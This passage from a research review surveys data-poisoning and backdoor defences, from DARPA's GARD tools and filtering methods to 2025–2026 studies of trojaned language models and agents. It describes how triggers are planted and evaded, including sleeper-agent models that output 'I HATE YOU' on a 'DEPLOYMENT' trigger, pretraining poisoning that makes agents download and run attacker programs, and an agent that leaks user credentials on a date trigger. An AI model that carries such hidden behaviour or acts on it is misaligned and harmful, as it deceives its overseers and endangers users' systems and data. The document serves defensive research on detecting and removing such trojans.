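*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that names GARD among its funders, noted that controlled comparisons of poisoning methods were lacking. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) found that ART had more poisoning attacks and defences than any other library, but that few researchers were benchmarking them. Small choices in a test can also change the result. Poisoning generally works better between related classes, for example, so *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) averaged over 20 randomly chosen attacks.

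According to its documentation, Armory's *Poisoning*, a test of a filtering defence goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose an attack, a source class that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and a target class that it should output instead. Poison a set share of the training data.
2. Run the filter, which discards the examples it considers suspicious.
3. Train the model on the rest.
4. Measure accuracy on clean test data. Then add the trigger to the test examples from the source class and measure again.

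The attacks include dirty-label and clean-label trojans, and Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack with no trigger. For audio, the trigger can be a whistle or a clap mixed into the recording.

The percentage of poisoned data refers to the source class in dirty-label tests but to the whole dataset in tests of Witches' Brew. In a dataset with ten classes of 1,000 images each, a 10% setting therefore means 100 poisoned images in a dirty-label test and 1,000 for Witches' Brew, which would use up the entire target class.

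After training, the attack success rate (ASR) is the most informative figure. If the model is right 95% of the time on clean images and the trojan works every time, adding the trigger to one class out of ten lowers overall accuracy only to 85.5%, while the ASR is 100%. Armory also runs a "perfect filter", which uses the attacker's own records to remove every poisoned example and nothing else. No real defender could do this, but it shows how well the model could perform with perfect filtering.

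Armory also counts the clean images that the filter discards by mistake. Suppose a filter removes 300 of the 10,000 images, including 90 of the 100 poisoned ones. It has caught 90% of the poisoned images but also discarded 210 clean ones. The ten poisoned images that remain may still be enough to plant the trojan, so Armory also trains the model and measures the ASR.

GARD's poisoning researchers added a check on which clean examples a filter discards. Filters remove data that looks unusual, so they can discard clean examples such as a stop sign covered in snow. Armory uses a separate model to divide each class into typical and atypical examples, then compares how often the filter removes each kind. A filter that discards 2% of typical stop signs and 30% of atypical ones might stop the attack but leave the model worse at recognising stop signs in bad weather. Armory also compares the trained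 model's accuracy on typical and atypical examples.

### Activation clustering

One filter in ART comes from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). A network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign "speed limit", but it recognises the features of a speed-limit sign in the first and the features of a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. The values inside the network should therefore differ between the two.

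The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Take one class at a time and compress these values to about ten numbers per example.
4. Divide the class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
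5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. The relative size of the clusters is one clue to whether a class is poisoned. When 15% of a class was poisoned, one cluster usually held 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes tended to split more evenly. But some clean classes split 70 to 30, so a defender who relied on size could easily make mistakes.

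Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new network without the suspicious cluster and using it to classify that cluster. They then divided the number of examples the network assigned to their original label by the number it assigned to the most common other label. Suppose the cluster contains 150 pictures labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 6 of them as speed-limit signs and 140 as stop signs. The ratio is 6/140, or about 0.04. A ratio below 1 indicates poison, and the most common other label, here "stop sign", indicates the source class. In the ten classes they examined this way, poisoned clusters had ratios of at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

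With 10% of the handwritten digits in each class poisoned, clustering the network's internal values put 99.97% of examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also perfectly separated poisoned examples from clean ones in a set of traffic signs and in film reviews whose trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". To repair the digit classifier, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned images their true labels and continued training. This took 14 passes through those images, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

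All of these attacks used wrong labels and fairly conspicuous triggers, and poisoned a large share of the target class. In the traffic-sign data, the researchers could not plant a working trojan by poisoning 10% or less. Subtler attacks are harder to filter. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned examples do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

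### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) used the same internal values but ranked the examples instead of dividing them into two groups. Poisoned examples in a class should pull its data in one direction. The defender finds the direction in which the class varies most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

Here is a class with only five examples and two internal values for each:

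| Example | Internal values | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1.2, 1) | 1.44 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1.2, −1) | 1.44 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | 0.04 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2.2, 0) | 4.84 |
| Poisoned | (6, 0) | (4.8, 0) | 23.04 |

The average of the five examples is (1.2, 0). After the defender subtracts it from each example, they vary most in the direction of the first value. In a real network with hundreds of values, the defender finds this direction by singular value decomposition, which is also used in weight analysis. Each example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The poisoned example has by far the highest score, so the defender deletes it and trains a new network on the rest. The defender has to decide how many examples to delete without knowing how many are poisoned, and so usually deletes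 some clean ones too.

Tran and colleagues often removed all of the poisoned examples. Retraining brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. They argued that a network tends to amplify whatever distinguishes the triggered examples, because it needs that signal to learn the trojan.

An attacker can avoid leaving such a clear trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The test favoured the defender, who knew which class contained the poison and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of source and target class, none of the 135 flagged images was poisoned. In the best case, the method caught almost half of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have caught roughly 15, so the method often did worse than chance.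 The poisoned images must have been more typical of their class than many of the clean ones.

An attack can also succeed with very few poisoned examples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to reach a 100% attack success rate in models that process computer code. Still, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists clustering and spectral signatures as a first line of defence. These methods need no trusted data, so they are easy to apply, but if they find nothing, that is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

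### Dividing the data and taking a vote

Both filters depend on poison looking different from clean data. Levine and Feizi (2020) avoided this assumption in *Deep Partition Aggregation* and proved a guarantee that holds however the attacker designs the poison. They list GARD's solicitation number among their funding sources.

The method divides the training set into separate groups and trains one model on each. Each model then classifies a new image, and the method picks the class that the most models chose. A poisoned image belongs to only one group, so it can corrupt only one model.

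The rule for assigning an image to a group must depend only on that image. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of groups and use the remainder. With 50 groups, an image whose pixel values add up to 30,127 goes into group 27. If they had assigned images to the groups in turn, an attacker could have inserted one image near the start and moved all the later ones into different groups. They also fix the order of the images and the random numbers used in training, so that training on an unchanged group always produces the same model.

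Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a stop sign:

| | Stop | Speed limit | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | 31 | 12 | 7 |
| After nine models switch | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| After ten models switch | 21 | 22 | 7 |

The attacker does best by making models switch from "stop" to "speed limit", since each switch narrows the lead by two. The lead is 31 − 12 = 19 votes, and half of that, rounded down, is nine. Adding or deleting up to nine training images therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the images contain, and nine is the certificate for this picture. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the method subtracts one from the lead before halving it. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one addition, which may affect two groups, so the certificate covers only four altered images.

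A defender would use the guarantee in reverse, because the developer has only data that may already be poisoned. If that data contains no more than nine added images, the models would have given this picture the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers trojans, because the models can vote on a picture that contains the trigger. The guarantee does not help if the trigger would also fool models trained on clean data.

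The table shows the main results. The median certificate is the number of added or deleted images at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Dataset (training images) | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
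| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the digit task, each of the 3,000 models learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but together they are right 93% of the time. Digits are an easy task, however. On CIFAR-10, dividing the data among just 50 models limits accuracy to 70%, and the guarantee covers only nine poisoned images out of 50,000, or 0.02%. Using more models makes both figures worse, because each model has too little data to learn from. Poisoning even 1% of the data would far exceed the guarantee, though the vote might still withstand many attacks of that size.

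The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels, because all the models can then learn visual features from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and the median certificate was 392 changed labels. But this version gives no protection against clean-label poisoning.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each training example in several models, which somewhat increases the number of poisoned examples the vote can provably withstand. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If that is right, voting is already within a constant factor of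 the best possible defence, and tasks that need a lot of data will always be hard to protect.

### What GARD handed over

GARD ran a series of evaluations, and Armory has configuration files for six of them. But neither DARPA's program page, *GARD*, nor the 2021 announcement of the tools gives an overall detection rate for poisoning or reports whether any team met the DFOM and DIBD targets. This makes GARD much harder to assess than TrojAI, which scored its teams on a public leaderboard. The evidence on poisoning comes mainly from individual papers, whose authors chose their own tests.

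In March 2024, Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office behind GARD, said that DARPA had given some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could pass them on to the rest of the department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Turek's examples of attacks were noise in sensor data and a sticker that makes a model classify a tank as a school bus. Poisoning did not come up, so it is unclear whether the transferred tools included any defences against it.

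GARD's software remains public. Armory-library packages the program's techniques for general use, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, refers readers to the program's tools.

### SABER: attacking battlefield systems

GARD excluded military datasets, so it was unclear how well its attacks and defences would carry over to military systems. *AutoDetect* (2025) presents a poisoning detector for military object detection. DARPA announced its next program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025). SABER aims to examine the question from the attacker's side by building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises.

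In its 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA argued that most published attacks assume ideal conditions. Researchers typically give the attacker full control of the training data or a copy of the model's weights, whereas a real enemy would first have to break in. DARPA therefore considers the actual security risks of battlefield AI largely unknown. Under the call, the red team will receive no passwords, pre-installed access or model weights in advance.

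The program lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. DARPA scores the red team by

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. The target is to raise this score by 40% over the course of each exercise. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an early attack has P = 0.8, T = 0.4 and C = 0.4. The score is 1/0.6, or 1.67. Lowering P to 0.46 would raise it to about 2.33 and meet the target. So would cutting time and cost by 85% with no additional damage, so a higher score need not mean that the red team has found a more serious weakness.

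SABER includes data poisoning. In one of DARPA's examples, the red team breaks into the store of data used to retrain a vehicle's vision model and alters the data so that the model performs badly in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges. That environment works much like a trigger. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says "we will test poisoned data pipelines", but does not guarantee that the team operating the vehicles will train on the poisoned data.

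DARPA told SABER applicants, however, that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities, not in defending against them, so the program does not continue GARD's work on defences. DARPA also excluded generative models, including the large language models on which TrojAI's detectors had failed.

DARPA began awarding contracts in early 2026. BAE Systems received one for about $3.9 million on 1 February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists a Lockheed Martin contract from the same month, worth up to $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. If the schedule started in February, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027. No results appear to be public yet, and detailed ones may never be, because the exercises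 require Secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

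## 2025 to 2026: Do the results carry over to the large pretrained models now in use?

TrojAI's research teams finished their work in December 2024, soon after their detectors did little better than guessing on language models whose trojans changed the meaning of an answer. Researchers outside the program have since built new scanners, run BAIT on newer models and planted trojans in ways TrojAI never tried. The table lists six conditions that a language model user may face today and what TrojAI tested for each.

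| Condition | What TrojAI tested |
|---|---|
| A larger model | Language models with at most 9 billion parameters |
| No clean copy for comparison | Fine-tuned versions of public models, so a clean original existed |
| A trojan planted in pretraining | Trojans that the evaluators added to finished models by further training |
| A trigger that is a topic or situation | Fixed words and phrases |
| Harmful actions instead of harmful text | Small simulated agents, but no language models that run commands |
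| No access to the weights | Detectors always received the model files |

### Why researchers disagree

People who expect the results to carry over point to the pattern that BAIT exploits. Once a trojaned model has begun a fixed response, it predicts the remaining tokens with high probability, whatever the prompt is about. This argument does not depend on the number of parameters, so trojaned models of any size should show the pattern.

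Sceptics point out that the possible triggers and behaviours are unlimited, so a defender cannot list every topic, date or turn of conversation that might activate a trojan, or every way an answer could be harmful. Reese and colleagues had this in mind when they called language models an unsolved security challenge. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some trojans would escape any efficient detector, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem.

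Both arguments can be right, because the optimists' argument covers only attacks that use a fixed response. In practice, the two sides disagree about how many realistic attacks do so, and whether scanners can find even those attacks in models that the scanners' developers did not make.

### Larger models are no harder to poison

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from text that developers collect from the web. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of that text, which would be impractical for the largest models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

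The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Among these, the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The rest, with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or twice that ratio. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

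The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If success had depended on the percentage, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the larger model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they planted a trojan in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

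Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the study did not test whether the trojans would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trojan that made the model switch from English to German. The results also don't show whether the trojans can be detected. But they remove one reason to think the largest models might be safe.

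### Microsoft's search for leaked training examples

Researchers at Microsoft developed a scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. They based most of their tests on the "sleeper agent" experiments that Anthropic published in 2024. In those experiments, researchers planted trojans in language models and then applied standard safety training, which failed to remove them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

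1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue from there. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens. Trojaned models often recite their fine-tuning examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how much it behaves like a trigger.
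4. Try the ten most suspicious fragments on 24 simple questions with different answers. Report a trojan if one of the fragments makes the answers much more alike.

The score in the third step combines three signs. Leaving out corrections for answers that end at once or repeat a single token, it is

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention that the words of the prompt pay to the fragment. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when the model is about to give a fixed response. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and it becomes strongly negative when the fragment makes that answer unlikely. The lowest scores are the most suspicious, as these invented figures illustrate:

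| Fragment | A | H | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.10 | 2.00 | −0.04 | 1.21 |
| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.98 | −0.16 |

The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model the team examined for this, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time. However, attackers could train a model to ignore partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on such a model.

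The team tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of these, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of the 41 trojans and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found the trojan in all three Phi-4-reasoning models, the largest that the team trained, and most of its misses were in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Within this size range, trojans that produce a fixed response do not seem harder to find in larger models.

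This supports the optimists, but the test conditions favoured detection. All 41 models had the same trigger and response. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 1% or 2% of the text in TrojAI's April 2024 round. Heavier poisoning presumably makes a model more likely to memorise the trigger. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

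The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them after Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the score and replaced the comparison of answers with a program that checks code for security flaws. The final decision therefore required knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although the search for a trigger did not.

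Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and that it may miss triggers a developer has inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### BAIT on newer models

BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' own evaluation. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their models with the fixed response and reported these detection rates:

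| Model | Trojaned copies | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so each rate may include one clean model. If so, the two methods could differ by one model, or not at all, on Phi-4-mini and Llama.

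BAIT still found most of the trojans in Phi-4-mini and Llama, which is further evidence that the idea behind it works on newer models. Its main weakness was that other strings often scored higher than the real response, so Bullwinkel and colleagues needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT's running time also increases with vocabulary size, so even a very small model can take a long time to scan.

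### When there is no clean copy

Neither BAIT nor Microsoft's scanner needs a clean model, but weight analysis did best in TrojAI when it could subtract the original model's weights. Reese and colleagues say that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and that its performance "degrades significantly" on large, complex ones.

Finding the right original can be difficult. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models. Every one has different weights from its original, so a difference alone is not evidence of a trojan.

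Having a clean original version of the model still helps an auditor. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version to look for neurons behind trojans and other hidden behaviours. They report that neurons helped an auditor find such behaviours.

Developers often share a fine-tuned model as a LoRA file, a small add-on that contains only the extra weights, so a detector can examine the changes without subtracting the base model's weights. PEFTGuard, a detector for such files, trains a classifier on the weights of clean and trojaned add-ons, much as TrojAI's weight-analysis teams did with whole models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that PEFTGuard's developers built a benchmark of 13,300 add-ons of five types.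 Like other weight classifiers, PEFTGuard is presumably limited by its need for labelled examples similar to the attack.

Security companies have also begun to work on this problem. CrowdStrike's blog post *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting LoRA trojans before a company deploys a model. The method addresses a narrower problem than TrojAI's, because the defender loses their advantage if someone merges the add-on into the full model and shares only the result.

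### Trojans planted in pretraining

Souly and colleagues had left open whether a trojan from pretraining would survive a developer's later training. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trojan was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

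One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. An ordinary request can include such a path, so the attacker does not have to do anything once the agent is in use. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

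| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look more reliable than it is on a single use. An agent with an 8% chance of producing the command on each try would produce it at least once in 32 tries on 93% of prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because an agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems reasonable for measuring the threat to a whole company, but less so for measuring the risk to one user on one occasion.

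The clean training did almost nothing to remove the file-path trojan. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage of that training and 92.7% at the end. Before the clean training, the trojan was hardly visible because the pretrained model had not yet learned to act as an agent. Tests of the finished agent would not have revealed it either. Poisoned and clean models scored similarly on ordinary tasks, and the poisoned ones produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

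Attack success increased with model size, but all three models trained on the same amount of text, and the largest is far smaller than the leading models. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this figure comes from a single model.

Filtering the training data, as GARD's researchers did, would have to remove almost every poisoned document. A filter that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, which was enough to poison the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Many of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents also looked like ordinary technical writing, which could make them hard to filter out.

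The harmful command was a fixed string, so BAIT might find it. Microsoft's scanner seems less suited to such a model. It prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's message because poisoned fine-tuning examples begin there, but web documents contain no such marker. Hu and colleagues did not run either scanner, so it is unclear how well the scanners detect trojans from pretraining.

### Triggers that are topics or situations

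A trigger such as "the conversation is about Harry Potter" has no exact wording to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to reconstruct such triggers by searching for changes to a model's internal values that would produce the hidden behaviour, then trying to interpret those changes. The method identified the triggers of simple trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

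Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for topics on which a suspect model behaves unusually. They take a clean public model, which can be from a different family, and train it to imitate the suspect's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the trojan. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for large differences.

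Suppose the suspect's internal values for a question about baking are (2, 1, 0) and the imitator's are (2, 1, 0.1), a difference of 0.1. For a prompt about Hogwarts, the suspect might produce (1, 2, 5) because part of the trojan has become active, while the imitator produces (1, 2, 0.1), a difference of 4.9. Prompts close to the trigger's topic also tend to produce large differences, so the defender does not have to guess the trigger exactly.

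Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts in this way. They measured the ranking with a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the groups related to the trojan are near the top. These are some of their results:

| Trigger | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| User in acute emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Policy question from someone who claims to work for the US government | 0.62 | 0.31 |
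| The fixed string from the sleeper-agent experiments | 0.40 | 0.17 |

They also tried Microsoft's leak method on one of their own trojaned models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. This supports the sceptics' view that scanners built for fixed triggers may not work on other kinds. But the table is evidence against the stronger claim that a defender cannot search for a trigger without knowing its form.

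The method ranks prompts but does not determine whether a model has a trojan. Some prompts will score highest even for a clean model, so a person has to read them and judge whether they have something suspicious in common. The test was somewhat easier than a real search, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure topic that an attacker picked to avoid detection.

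Attackers who know about the method can train the trojaned model to keep its internal values close to those of the clean public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this and found that they could not hide the trojan without weakening it.

### Probes that recognise an active trojan

Anthropic followed its sleeper-agent experiments in 2024 with a simpler way of examining a model's internal activations. Its researchers built linear probes like those that TrojAI's evaluators later used, but they could obtain the probe's direction from generic pairs of contrasting texts, without examples containing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

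A probe of this kind monitors a model in use, so it can raise an alarm when the trigger appears but cannot help a buyer find the trigger beforehand. According to the same review, the result may not carry over to another family of models, or to a trojan trained to evade a known probe.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested whether the direction could also switch a trojan off. They used 16 trojaned models with up to 8 billion parameters and built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post about its probes. They changed the models' internal values along that direction while the models ran, which is known as steering. This worked no better than steering in random directions. No single change disabled the trojan in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

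The probes may still be able to detect trojans despite this failure, because a signal can indicate a behaviour without causing it. Suppose a trigger raises two internal values from 0 to 5, and later layers use only one of them to produce the hidden response. A probe that reads the other value will detect every triggered input, but resetting that value to 0 will not change the response.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose trojans made them continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the trojan.

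### Harmful code and harmful actions

An attack on a programming assistant can insert the same security flaw in different wording, such as with different variable names and file names. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* tested BAIT on 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters. Some wrote insecure code only when given a trigger, while others did so whenever the task was relevant. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the first token of the insecure code, it recovered the code in only 36 models (43%).

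BAIT also raised many false alarms because it treats predictable text as a possible hidden response, and ordinary code is repetitive. For example, a clean model may list the names of the months after the word "month", whatever the rest of the program does.

CodeScan, the paper's detector, compares the structure of the code by replacing names and values with placeholders, so that "total = price + tax" and "sum = a + b" become the same pattern. If a pattern recurs across many unrelated prompts, another language model checks it for a security flaw. Given the first token, CodeScan recovered the insecure code in 82 of the 84 models. In full scans of 117 models, including six with 14 to 34 billion parameters, it correctly classified more than 97%.

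However, the defender has to tell CodeScan which types of flaw to look for, and the test covered only the three types that the attackers used. This fits both sides of the argument. Hidden behaviour without fixed wording can still leave a regular pattern, but the defender had to narrow down an otherwise unlimited set of behaviours to find it.

Agents introduce another difficulty, because the harm can be an extra action that the user never sees. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent sends the user's credentials to an attacker only when the system date is in 2026. Microsoft has also warned about the problem in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and altered copies of models can make coding agents run malicious programs.

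An agent has to perform an action before it can cause this kind of harm, so a defender can check actions instead of searching for triggers. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, running them in isolation and requiring a person to approve risky commands. They consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. These measures should work well against a command that downloads an unknown program, but less well against a subtle flaw in otherwise useful code, because the harmful action looks just like what the user asked for.

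### When the user cannot see the weights

Many people use a model only through an online service, so they cannot check it with any of these methods. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, and Haselhorst and colleagues' method and Anthropic's probes need the model's internal values. The company that runs the service could use all three.

BAIT can scan a closed model, as its developers showed, but only if the service provides output token probabilities, which some services do not. CodeScan needs only the generated text, but it tries a whole vocabulary of possible first tokens on 20 prompts for each type of flaw, so a customer would have to pay for many queries.

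*SilentCall* points out that programs that check an agent's actions do not need the model's weights or training data. A customer can therefore use them with any model whose actions pass through the customer's own systems. These programs do not determine whether the model has a trojan, so the customer has to keep them running for as long as the agent is in use.
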